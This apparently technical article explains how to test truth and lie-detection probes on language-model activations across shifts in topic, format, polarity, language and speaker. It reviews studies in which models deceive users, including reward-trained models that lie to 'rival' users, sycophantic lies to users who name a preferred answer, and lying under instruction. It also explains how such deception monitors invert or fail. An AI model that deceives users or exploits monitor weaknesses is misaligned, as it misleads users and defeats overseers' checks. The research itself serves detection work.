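# Choosing what to hold out when testing language-model truth probes: topic, format, polarity, language and speaker

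## What a truth probe is and what a shift test measures

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to predict whether a statement is true. Researchers build truth probes because a model can repeat a common misconception, or give a wrong answer when told to, while its activations still distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. A working probe would let a developer check a model's statements without already knowing the facts.

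A probe learns from a limited set of examples, often short sentences about cities or chemical elements, but its users want to apply it to other text. In a shift test, the tester measures how well this works by training the probe on one kind of data and scoring it on data that differ in a chosen respect. Accuracy can drop steeply. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probe classified 82% of new TruthfulQA items correctly but averaged 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%.

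### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector, or list of numbers, for each token, and these vectors are called activations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a ten-token sentence yields 320 vectors, and a probe usually reads one of them.

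In models of this type, a token's vector draws only on that token and the ones before it, so only a vector at the end of a statement can reflect the whole statement. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested which positions matter in LLaMA-2-13B. They gave the model a prompt ending with the false claim that Chicago is in Canada. At one token and one layer at a time, they swapped in the activation from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and recorded how far the model's prediction moved from FALSE towards TRUE. The swap mattered at the city name, the statement's last word, the full stop after it, and the very end of the prompt. They took their vectors from the full stop because the main variation at the last word sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether true or false.

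A probe's accuracy also depends on the layer it reads. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes were nearly perfect from layer 4 onward for sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", but became accurate only much deeper in the model for equations such as 37 + 15 = 52. A probe's score therefore applies only to the model, layer and token position at which it was measured.

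### Training the probe

To train a probe, the tester runs each labelled statement through the model, stores the chosen vector h, and fits a classifier to the vectors and their labels. The model's own weights stay fixed. The usual classifier is logistic regression:

p(true) = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, and w·h is the total after each number is multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid function maps this total plus a constant offset, b, to a value between 0 and 1. Training finds the w and b that make the labels most probable, by minimising the sum of −log p(true) over the true statements and −log(1 − p(true)) over the false ones.

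The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along it a given activation lies. Many papers call w the "truth direction", but training doesn't guarantee that it tracks truth. Training favors any direction that separates the two sets of examples, including one that tracks another property, such as how likely the text is.

The main alternative needs no optimisation. It takes the average activation over the true statements and subtracts the average over the false ones:

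w = mean(h for true statements) − mean(h for false statements)

Marks and Tegmark argue for this difference-of-means probe because other features can interfere with logistic regression. If the activations also vary with a second feature whose direction is not at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts w away from that feature, because the tilt widens the margin between the training classes. The difference of means still points from the average false statement to the average true one. On the larger LLaMA-2 models, the two methods classified new datasets about equally well, but shifting activations along the difference-of-means direction usually changed the model's own true-or-false judgements more. In the TruthfulQA experiment, logistic regression scored higher than the difference of means, with 82% against 77% on new TruthfulQA items and 54% against 51% on the other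 datasets.

### Early history, 2022–2023

Linear probes came from image recognition. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Alain and Bengio used them to read image classes from the layers of vision networks. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth in language models without using labels. They wrote out both answers to each yes-or-no question and trained a sigmoid probe to give the two answers probabilities that add up to one and are far from one half. It averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used labels and a small nonlinear network instead of a linear probe. They collected 6,084 statements on six topics and tested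 on each topic after training on the other five, reaching average accuracies of 71% to 83% depending on the model. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that these probes failed on statements containing "not", and much of the later testing responds to that failure. These models were far weaker than current ones, so the accuracies are now of historical interest.

### AUROC and inversion

Most recent papers score probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, counting a tie as half. For example, three true and three false items give nine pairs to compare.

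| Probe | Scores of true items | Scores of false items | Pairs in the right order | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 | 8 of 9 | 0.89 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 4.5 of 9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 | 0 of 9 | 0 |

Probe A makes one mistake, ranking the false item at 0.6 above the true item at 0.4. Probe B is useless, and adjusting its scores would not help. Probe C separates the two classes perfectly but in the wrong order. Someone who knew this could reverse the sign of w and get an AUROC of 1, so an AUROC of 0 means that the information is present but the probe's scores are reversed. Any AUROC below 0.5 is an inversion, though a value like 0.47 on a small test set may be noise.

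A shift can fully invert a probe's ranking of true and false statements. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative sentences about cities and applied them to negated ones, and the AUROC at layers 4 to 10 was close to 0. For a user who does not know about the reversal, this is worse than chance, because the probe passes false statements and flags true ones.

AUROC and accuracy are not interchangeable, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a shift in the data lowers every score, so that true items get 0.4 and false items 0.1, AUROC stays at 1 while a fixed cut-off of 0.5 labels every item false. Pooling can also mislead. If a probe ranks affirmative statements perfectly and negated ones exactly backwards, the combined AUROC can be 0.5, as if the scores carried no information about truth.

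### Four targets

Papers use "truth", "honesty" and "deception" for different labels. A probe's target may be whether a statement the model reads is true, whether the model believes it, whether the model's own answer is correct, or whether the model is lying. For example, suppose a model wrongly treats Sydney as the capital of Australia. The input "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true, but the model does not believe it. When asked for the capital, the model answers "Sydney", which is incorrect but not a lie. If told to lie, it may answer "Canberra", which is a lie even though it is correct.

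Datasets of bare statements label each statement by whether it is true in the world. Azaria and Mitchell built most of theirs from reference tables, pairing an element or a company with a property from its own row to make a true statement and from another row to make a false one. Marks and Tegmark restrict "truth" to this sense. They count the last sentence of "Answer this question incorrectly: what country is Paris in? Paris is in Egypt" as false, even though writing it obeys the instruction. They also kept to facts that their models very probably knew, so their labels should closely match what the models believe. On harder material, the truth and the model's belief differ more often.

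A belief label has to come from the model. Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, and in practice researchers use a behavioural stand-in, the answer a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a different one. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) elicits this answer separately and checks that it is consistent across related questions. *Telling FIBS* (2026) keeps a multiple-choice question only if the model picks the same letter in all ten runs. Burns and colleagues also wanted to detect belief, which they called "latent knowledge", but they scored their probe against the datasets' correct answers.

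Question-answering datasets label whether an answer is correct, but it is often unclear who produced the answer. Liu and colleagues set out to separate a model's correct outputs from its incorrect ones, but they took the wrong answers from multiple-choice options or had another model, such as GPT-4 Turbo, write convincing falsehoods. A probe trained on such data has learned from text that the tested model read rather than wrote, so what it detects is closer to statement truth than to the model's own errors.

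To label a response as a lie, researchers need to label both what the model believes and what it answers. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, first asked a model science and mathematics exam questions without any context. They then asked again with an invented biography of an expert user who names a preferred answer, and labelled the response a lie if the model dropped its first answer for the user's. A simpler method is to label responses by whether the model was told to lie. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) contrasts a plain question with the same question after "Tell a lie." This works only if the model knows the answer and obeys. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) cites evidence that models trained specifically to lie, which researchers call model organisms, often do not hold the belief they deny, so they can fail this condition too.

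Readers can't tell much about a probe from its name. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluates eight linear probes for truth, lying or deception and identifies training data as the biggest difference between them. The token position a probe reads can also depend on what it is meant to detect. In *Did you lie?* (2026), the model answers a follow-up question about whether it has just lied, and the probe reads the "yes" or "no" in that answer.

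### One fact along five axes

An axis is one way inputs can vary. It is held out when the test data take values on it that never occur in the probe's training data, for example when a probe is trained only on affirmative sentences and tested on negated ones. The examples below vary "Paris is in France" along each of the five axes.

| Axis | Changed text | Truth value |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | "Hydrogen has the atomic number 1" | New fact, needs its own label |
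| Format | The question "Which country is Paris in?" followed by the answer "France" | Kept |
| Polarity | "Paris is not in France" | Reversed |
| Language | "París está en Francia" | Kept |
| Attributed speaker | "A notorious liar says that Paris is in France" | Kept for the quoted claim |

Polarity is the only axis on which the minimal edit reverses the truth value. A true negated statement therefore also needs a different country, as in "Paris is not in Australia."

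Format ranges from bare statements to full conversations. It also covers whether the tested model wrote its side of a conversation (on-policy text) or the experimenter wrote it (prefilled text).

The attributed speaker is the person or character who makes the statement in the text. Changing the speaker doesn't affect whether a statement is true, but it can affect whether the statement is labeled a lie. For example, someone who believes that Paris is in Belgium lies if they say it is in France. A persona is a character that the model itself plays. Ying and colleagues prompted a model with "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world" and labeled true statements as lies, because the user would expect false ones. If a probe learned truth from those labels, it would learn it with the sign reversed. The probe they trained on this dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary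 facts.

It is hard to change one axis alone. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the token under the probe changed from a full stop to a colon. They had to run a control with a full stop in both versions to rule out punctuation as the cause of their results. Changing the dataset usually changes several things at once. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) separates three of them within medical question answering, and found that changing the source collection hurt probe performance more than changing the specialty or the style of language, even when both collections consisted of exam questions.

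### Frozen probes and ceiling probes

A frozen probe keeps the same weights w and bias b in every test condition. If its score falls after a shift, the activations may carry less information about truth in the new condition, or they may carry it along a different direction. The score alone doesn't show which. To help find out, the tester can train a second probe, called a ceiling probe, on part of the shifted data and score it on the rest, using the same layer and token position.

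Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on claims about two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." The probe reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on the same kind of claim about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city claims reached 0.82, so a linear probe with a different direction could recover most of the missing performance. On their hardest arithmetic task, by contrast, even a probe trained and tested on that task reached only 0.59 when the prompt included the correctness question. We could therefore learn almost nothing about a frozen probe's quality from a near-chance score there.

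Ying and colleagues found an even wider gap. Probes trained on other domains scored about 0.55 on the sycophantic lies and on the dishonest-persona data, while probes trained on those datasets scored above 0.95. A single probe trained on all the domains also did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it. However, the joint probe's training data included every domain, so its success does not predict how well it would do on a new one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends reporting results for one frozen direction across conditions alongside results for refitted probes, and warns that a below-chance score does not by itself show that truth has disappeared from the activations.

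Sometimes a fall in the ceiling explains nearly the whole drop. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, probed small models trained to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. The target was a statistical quantity, and the score was R², the share of its variance that the probe predicts. After a shift in the data the score fell from 0.64 to 0.40. Because Garg had generated the data, the best score attainable from the full input was calculable, and it fell too, from 0.82 to 0.47. Garg also computed a floor, the score attainable from a few simple inputs alone, which rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The share of the available range that the probe recovered is

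(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

This was 0.78 before the shift and 0.82 after it. The new data contained less information about the target, and the models represented the remaining information about as well as before.

Nobody can calculate such a bound for truth in a large language model, and a ceiling probe only estimates it. The estimate is too low when there are few training examples. It can also be too high, because a ceiling probe trains on the shifted data and will use any rival label that correlates with truth there.

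## List what else the probe could have learned

A rival label is any property other than truth that separates the true statements from the false ones in a probe's training data. For simple statements about cities, for instance, the true ones are also the ones that are more probable as text and that an informed speaker would believe. A tester needs to list these rivals before choosing which axis to hold out, because the tester can distinguish truth from a rival label only if the two agree in the training data and disagree in the test data.

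*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) used the same idea for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. A model can do well on ordinary examples by checking whether the two sentences share words. The test set therefore included pairs on which this shortcut fails, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor." Marks and Tegmark similarly argued that if a feature correlates with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in another, training a truth probe on both should steer it away from that feature.

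### Agreement rates

Suppose that a probe ignores truth and tracks a rival label perfectly. It is right whenever the rival label matches the truth and wrong whenever it doesn't:

accuracy = share of test items on which the rival label agrees with truth

If a rival label agrees with truth on 95% of statements about a new topic, a probe that tracks the rival label scores 95%, and a tester could easily mistake that for successful transfer. On data where the two agree only 20% of the time, the same probe scores 20%. A probe that tracks truth scores 100% on both. At 50% agreement, the rival-tracking probe scores 50%, but so does a probe that has learned nothing useful, so it helps to find data where the rival label is usually the opposite of truth rather than unrelated to it.

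Real probes read a rival label imperfectly. If a probe reads it correctly on a share r of items, whether or not it agrees with truth there, and the agreement rate is a, then

accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − a)

With r = 0.9, the two scores become 86% and 26%, which are still easy to tell apart.

A test set with high agreement can still be useful if the tester can pick out the items on which the truth and rival labels conflict. A set of 1,000 items with 95% agreement has 50 of these, and on them a truth-tracking probe scores 100% and a rival-tracking probe 0%. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Dylan Jayabahu gives a rough minimum size for a test set with enough conflict items: the number needed divided by the share of items that conflict. To get 25 conflict items, a tester needs 100 items at 75% agreement, 500 at 95% and 2,500 at 99%, while a set with 100% agreement has no conflict items at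 any size.

Some agreement rates can be worked out before anyone trains a probe. One example is the label that records whether the model was told to lie. Given equal numbers of trials under an honest and a deceptive instruction, all of them trials on which the deceptive one really calls for a lie, Jayabahu shows that this label matches what the model actually did at the rate

agreement = ½ × [(1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the deceptive instruction]

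In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of trials when instructed to be honest and 68.8% when instructed to deceive, so the agreement between instruction and behavior was 0.785. Gemma-2-9B followed both instructions every time, for an agreement of 1. Its responses therefore could not be used to distinguish a probe that detects lying from one that detects an instruction to lie.

### Wording, likelihood and the model's own judgement

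To measure how well a truth probe could do from surface wording alone, Garg trained classifiers on the words and character sequences in Marks and Tegmark's statements, without any language model, and compared them with the published probes on the same transfers. All figures below are accuracies, and guessing gives 0.50.

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording only | Probe, LLaMA-2-13B | Probe, LLaMA-2-70B |
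|---|---|---|---|---|
| "x is larger than y" | "x is smaller than y" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Cities, affirmative | Cities, negated | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, affirmative and negated | Translations, negated | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

A classifier that used only wording was 99% accurate on new "larger than" statements, presumably because a statement that begins with a large number is usually true. Changing "larger" to "smaller" reverses every such cue, and the classifier got every item wrong. The 13B probe did almost as badly, as expected if it had learned the same cues. The wording classifier scored 0.35 for cities because it had memorised its training pairs, and the negated dataset repeats each pair with the opposite label. In the last two rows, the wording classifiers fell to chance while the probes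 stayed above 95%, so wording can't explain the probes' transfer.

Text likelihood is harder to rule out by changing the topic. Marks and Tegmark compared the truth of each statement with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to it. The correlation was +0.85 for statements about cities and +0.95 for translations, but −0.63 and −0.89 for the negated versions. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country was France. They also trained probes on text that wasn't factual, labelled by whether its last token was the most likely or the hundredth most likely continuation. These probes classified the affirmative translations accurately but did worse than chance on datasets where likelihood and truth conflict. A probe that had learned only likelihood would therefore pass a test that shifts from cities to translations and fail one that shifts to negated statements.

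A probe may also have learned the model's opinion of its own answer, which can carry over to a new topic. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, had four models of up to 14 billion parameters answer maths questions and questions about film actors, eight times each. Lu kept the questions that had at least one right and one wrong answer, took one of each, and asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct. The useful cases are those where the model's opinion was mistaken. A correctness probe should rank right answers that the model rejected above wrong answers that it endorsed.

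Lu trained difference-of-means probes on correctness labels alone, using one subject, and tested them on the conflict cases from the other. In all eight combinations of model and transfer direction, the probes ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct ones, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874 for that reversed order. The test used only selected cases in which the model was confident in its judgement, so it doesn't show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use. The result counts as a failure if the probe is meant to detect errors, because it then needs to flag wrong answers the model believes, but a probe that follows the model's own judgement may be enough for detecting lies.

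### The ally and rival game

The clearest demonstration of a competing label comes from a game that Jayabahu designed so that the truth label and its main competitor match on every training example. A system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user then claims to be either the model's ally or its rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and which letter stands for which value changes at random from trial to trial.

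Jayabahu records four labels for each trial. The table shows them for a flag set to 1, using a code where L means 0 and K means 1.

| Label | Definition | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | The bit for an ally, its opposite for a rival | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | 0 if it comes first alphabetically, 1 if second | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Actual answer | The model's letter, converted back to a bit | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

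The probe is a logistic regression that reads the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, and predicts the secret bit. If a tester trains it only on ally trials, where the model has no reason to lie, the truth and the prescribed answer are the same number on every trial. Training a "truth probe" is then the same calculation as training a "prescribed-answer probe", and gives the same w and b. More ally trials would not distinguish the two, and neither would perfect accuracy on new ally trials. The random code does rule out one other possibility, that the probe learned the prescribed letter, because that letter varies independently of the answer.

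With a rival user, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth. Let s₁ be the probe's score on a random rival trial whose bit is 1, and s₀ its score on one whose bit is 0. Then

AUROC for truth = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

The prescribed answer is 1 exactly when the bit is 0, so the two groups trade places:

AUROC for the prescribed answer = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

Adding the two lines gives P(s₁ > s₀) + P(s₀ > s₁) + P(s₁ = s₀), which covers every possible pair and so equals 1. A truth AUROC of 0.006 is therefore the same result as a prescribed-answer AUROC of 0.994. This equivalence follows from the labels, so it holds for any model or layer.

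Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B for this game, rewarding it for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. The trained model gave rivals a false answer on every trial. At its final layer, the probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 across three training runs. A probe trained on a mixture of ally and rival trials, all labelled with the true bit, scored 1.000 in all three. The results were similar for four other reward-trained models that lied to rivals on at least 99.6% of trials, with AUROCs of 0.000 to 0.056 for ally training and 1.000 for mixed training. They were also similar for Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B when a system prompt told them to deceive rivals, without reward training.

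The mixed probe did more than reverse the sign of the ally probe. Recovering the truth from the prescribed answer requires keeping that answer for allies and flipping it for rivals, which a linear probe can't do from the prescribed answer and the user's role alone. The activations must have held further information about the bit, so the score of 0.006 doesn't show that the model had stopped representing it.

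The shared labels don't force a probe to invert. In two other reward-trained models, based on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the ally-trained probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials. These models had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. Even in the models with inverted final layers, ally-trained probes often ranked the trials correctly at earlier layers. Ally data are consistent with both readings, so only rival trials show which one a given probe follows.

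The experiment covers a single game in which each answer is one token, and nobody knows whether the same labels would cause the same problem in long conversations. The mixed probe also had about twice as much training data (700 trials compared with roughly 350), and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal amounts. The mixed probe's success therefore shows that the bit was recoverable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Mixed training also requires labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have if nobody has yet caught the model lying.

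The most serious limit is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of the input. Jayabahu tested this with prompts that give two quantities and a rule, such as "the bit is 1 if P is holding fewer than Q", so the model has to work out the bit. In Gemma-2-9B, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000. When the prompt stated the bit, the probe could read it by layer 4. The delay counts against simple copying, but this model lied on only about half of its rival trials, and three attempts to train a model to lie reliably on the harder task failed.

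The harder task also let Jayabahu plant a shortcut. With the rule fixed in one direction, the bit always matched whether the first quantity was larger. A probe trained on these trials was perfect by layer 8. When the rule changed direction, the probe's AUROC at layers 16 and 20 was exactly 0, as the agreement arithmetic predicts for a rival label whose agreement with the bit falls from 100% to none.

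### Refitting the probe for every prompt

The same ambiguity can make two prompts look different even when the model represents the truth in much the same way under both. Jayabahu wrote 15 versions of the system prompt that tells Llama-3.1-8B how to treat rivals, without changing the model's weights. One version served as the reference. For each of the other 14, a new probe was trained on that version's ally trials and tested on its rival trials, with AUROCs ranging from 0.080 to 1.000. A single frozen probe from the reference version scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same 14.

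In the extreme case, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials. The model's behaviour didn't explain the spread either. Two versions produced lies to rivals at almost the same rate (80.3% and 80.5%), but their refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. Many directions separate the ally trials equally well, and a small change of wording can evidently change which one training selects.

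These refitted probes are not ceiling probes, because their training data included no labelled rival trials. Freezing a probe has its own weakness, though, because the probe may not transfer to a new task. When Jayabahu applied a mixed probe from the game with a stated bit, unchanged, to the task where Gemma-2-9B had to infer the bit, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes trained on the new task reached 1.000.

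### Which axis separates which rival

Six rival labels cover most of the problems that researchers have reported:

- **Likelihood** is how probable the model finds the text. It often overlaps with style and with how frequently a claim appears in the training corpus, both of which *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) names as confounds in natural text.
- **Truth without "not"** is whether the statement would be true if one deleted the negation. It equals truth for every affirmative statement and is its opposite for every negated one.
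- **Template cues** are words or layout that happen to go with true items, such as the number words in "larger than" statements.
- **Instruction** is whether the prompt told the model to be honest or to lie.
- **Prescribed answer** is the answer that the task calls for.
- **Speaker's belief** is what a person in the text takes to be true, a confound that *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) discusses along with how common a belief is.

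The table shows the usual effect of changing one axis when the rival label matched truth in the probe's training data. "Yes" means the change normally makes the two differ.

| Axis | Likelihood | Truth without "not" | Template cues | Instruction | Prescribed answer | Speaker's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Rarely | No | Often | No | No | Rarely |
| Format | If the context makes false answers likelier | No | Yes | If true answers also follow an instruction to lie | If the task calls for false answers | No |
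| Polarity | Yes | Yes | Often | No | No | No |
| Language | Rarely | No | Word cues only | No | No | No |
| Attributed speaker | If falsehoods suit the speaker | No | No | If one persona prompt precedes both true and false answers | If the speaker's role calls for false answers | If the speaker is mistaken |

Some of these entries rest on the experiments above, and others, including the whole language row, rest only on reasoning from the definitions. "Paris is in France" is still more probable than "Paris is in Australia" when both are translated into Spanish, so a probe that tracks likelihood across languages should pass a test on a held-out language. Translation replaces the English words that a probe might have relied on, but it doesn't change the instruction or the speaker.

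Of these axes, only polarity reliably exposes a probe that tracks whether a statement would be true with "not" removed. Such probes occur, especially in early layers. Following a model of polarity by Bürger and colleagues, Poulis and colleagues separated a direction that reverses under negation from one that doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the other about 0.1. Negation doesn't separate truth from the answer the assistant is supposed to give, however, because an honest assistant should still give the true answer to a negated question.

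The conditional entries matter most for format and speaker. Moving from bare statements to a conversation changes the text a great deal, but if the user wants correct answers and the assistant gives them, the answer the task calls for is still always the true one. To separate the two, the tester has to include conversations in which the task calls for a falsehood. Some alternatives to truth are easier to test directly than through an ordinary change of format or speaker. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* uses test sets in which truth conflicts with likelihood, a persona's belief or compliance with an instruction.

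A "No" or "Rarely" in the table limits what a tester can learn from a good score. Suppose a tester thinks it equally probable that a probe tracks truth or likelihood, and the probe then scores 95% on a new topic where the two agree on 95% of items. A truth probe with a few errors would get that score, and so would a perfect likelihood probe, so the tester should still be close to undecided. The same score on data with 20% agreement would almost rule out likelihood, but it would not help the tester distinguish truth from a third label, such as the prescribed answer, that agreed with truth in both tests.

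Repeating an uninformative test on more datasets doesn't make it more informative. Ying and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. None of the five datasets includes a user who wants a wrong answer, and these twenty successful transfers did not predict the near-chance scores on sycophantic lies.

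## Hold out the subject matter

To hold out a topic, a tester puts all the statements about it in the test set and trains the probe on other topics. A random split would put statements about cities, for example, in both sets, so it would only measure how well the probe handles new statements on familiar topics. With several topics, the tester can hold out each one in turn, as Azaria and Mitchell did with their six.

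The tester should first balance the answers. Marks and Tegmark paired each city once with its real country and once with a wrong one, drawing each wrong country in proportion to how often it appeared in the true statements. Otherwise, statements ending in "China" would mostly have been true, and a probe could have learned to favour that word.

The tester also has to choose the probe's layer and other settings without looking at the held-out subject. Picking the layer that scores best on that subject would overstate how well the probe will do on a subject without labels. Liu and colleagues tuned their probe's settings only on the tasks that supplied training data.

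### Subject, kind of truth and work

Papers use "topic" or "domain" for three different changes.

| What changes | Training example | Test example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | "The city of Paris is in France" | "Hydrogen has the atomic number 1" |
| Kind of truth | "Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes" | "Peter Pan can fly" |
| Work needed to judge it | "The city of Paris is in France" | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund" |

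Test statements can differ from the probe's training statements in subject, in kind of truth, and in how much work they take to judge. A new subject requires different facts. A new kind of truth changes what makes a statement true, which may be the world, a definition, a valid inference, a story or a moral norm. Statements that take more work require the model to look up and combine more pieces of information. Replacing one dataset with another often changes all three, and usually the format as well.

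### Early transfer results, 2023–2024

Each of Marks and Tegmark's main datasets has its own topic and sentence template, so training a probe on one and testing it on another changes both the topic and the template. Probes trained on number comparisons transferred to Spanish–English translations, which wording alone could not explain. In the 13B and 70B models, this transfer held for all three training methods they tried.

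Transfer was better in larger models. In the 7B model, the number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". The 13B model separated true from false comparisons, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller". In the 70B model, the two directions agreed. Marks and Tegmark took this as evidence that larger models represent truth more abstractly. They acknowledged that they could not distinguish truth from common belief using only simple, uncontroversial statements. Holding out another subject would not have solved this problem if its statements were also simple and uncontroversial.

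Liu and colleagues tested whether more varied training data would help. They collected 49 datasets covering 17 tasks, trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 of the tasks, and tested them on the other eight datasets, which covered closed-book question answering, summarisation and sentence completion. They then added training data that was increasingly similar to each test set. The table gives average accuracies for LLaMA-2-7B-chat; guessing would give 50%.

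| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of means | Fine-tuning the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other tasks only | 69.2% | 70.5% | 77.7% |
| Plus other datasets from the same task | 71.4% | 69.5% | 76.1% |
| Plus the test dataset's own training items | 79.1% | 71.6% | 85.2% |

Their probe trained on TruthfulQA alone had averaged 54% on the same eight datasets, so training on a variety of datasets helped a lot. Variety mattered more than the number of examples, since ten per dataset worked about as well as 800. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 64.8%. The difference-of-means probe reached 77.1% on another model, Mistral-7B.

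The last row of the table may overstate how much truth information a probe can extract. On XSum, a set of news summaries, logistic regression scored 64% after training on other tasks, 66% with other summarisation data added, and 90% with XSum itself. The false summaries appear to come from GPT-4 Turbo and the true ones from the original dataset, so the probe may have learned to distinguish the two sources.

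Both of these studies label text that the model reads, not answers that it writes.

### Probes for the model's own answers

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, used answers that the tested model had generated. A second language model labelled each one correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference answer. They used seven question sets: three on general knowledge, one on reading passages, one on biology and two on mathematics. Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and they repeated the tests on Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

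Probes transferred among the general-knowledge sets but did much worse when moving to or from biology and mathematics. Training on the other six sets together did not close the gap, and neither did a more complex probe that learned to route each input to one of 16 small networks. Even the best weighted combination found of the six other probes' directions, with weights chosen using labelled data from the target task, fell short of a probe trained on that task, so the target task's direction was not a mixture of the other six.

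This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that varied data helps, but they used 41 training sets rather than six, and the labels differ too. A model can often recognise a falsehood that someone else wrote. When it gives a wrong answer, it may well represent that answer as true, so its activations may contain no sign of falsehood. A probe for the model's own errors may instead have to rely on signs of uncertainty or difficulty, which could differ between recalling a name and solving a word problem.

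To explain the failures, Azizian and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between probe directions, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Most pairs were below 0.5, and probes with more similar directions tended to transfer better (r = 0.59). *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports lower values for three other question sets, including one on biology, with no pair above 0.31 across five models of up to 8 billion parameters.

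When a probe fails on a new dataset, something other than the change of subject may be the cause. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, a set of correct and invented answers, while a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. TruthfulQA pairs misconceptions with correct answers, but HaluEval items also include a passage to read, so the format changed along with the content. Training probes on several datasets improved transfer in all five instruction-tuned models tested. For Qwen2-7B, the gains were 31 points on science questions and 28 on common-sense questions. GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, gained almost nothing.

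### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues varied the kind of truth while keeping most other things similar. For definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth, they had Gemini 3 Pro write about 600 true and 600 false claims each. For ethical truth, they took 4,000 short items from an existing dataset. The false claims were made in several ways, such as inserting "not", changing a number or substituting a wrong fact, so no single wording marked a claim as false.

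The probes read prefilled text. In the four sets of claims, the user asks for a fact and the assistant's reply is the claim. In the ethical set, the user describes an action and the assistant judges whether it is wrong. The probes were logistic regressions on the average activation over the reply at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

Probes transferred well among the five kinds. For example, a probe trained on definitions reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. These scores are probably somewhat inflated, because Ying and colleagues chose the layer, classifier type and token-averaging method to maximise transfer among these same datasets.

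They then tested two kinds of lying. To elicit sycophantic lies, they used four invented expert biographies, and the model abandoned its first answer for the user's on 8.5% of the questions. They paired each lie with an honest response to the same question and biography, but this time the user named the answer the model already preferred. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't tell the lies from the honest responses by detecting agreement. The model wrote these responses itself.

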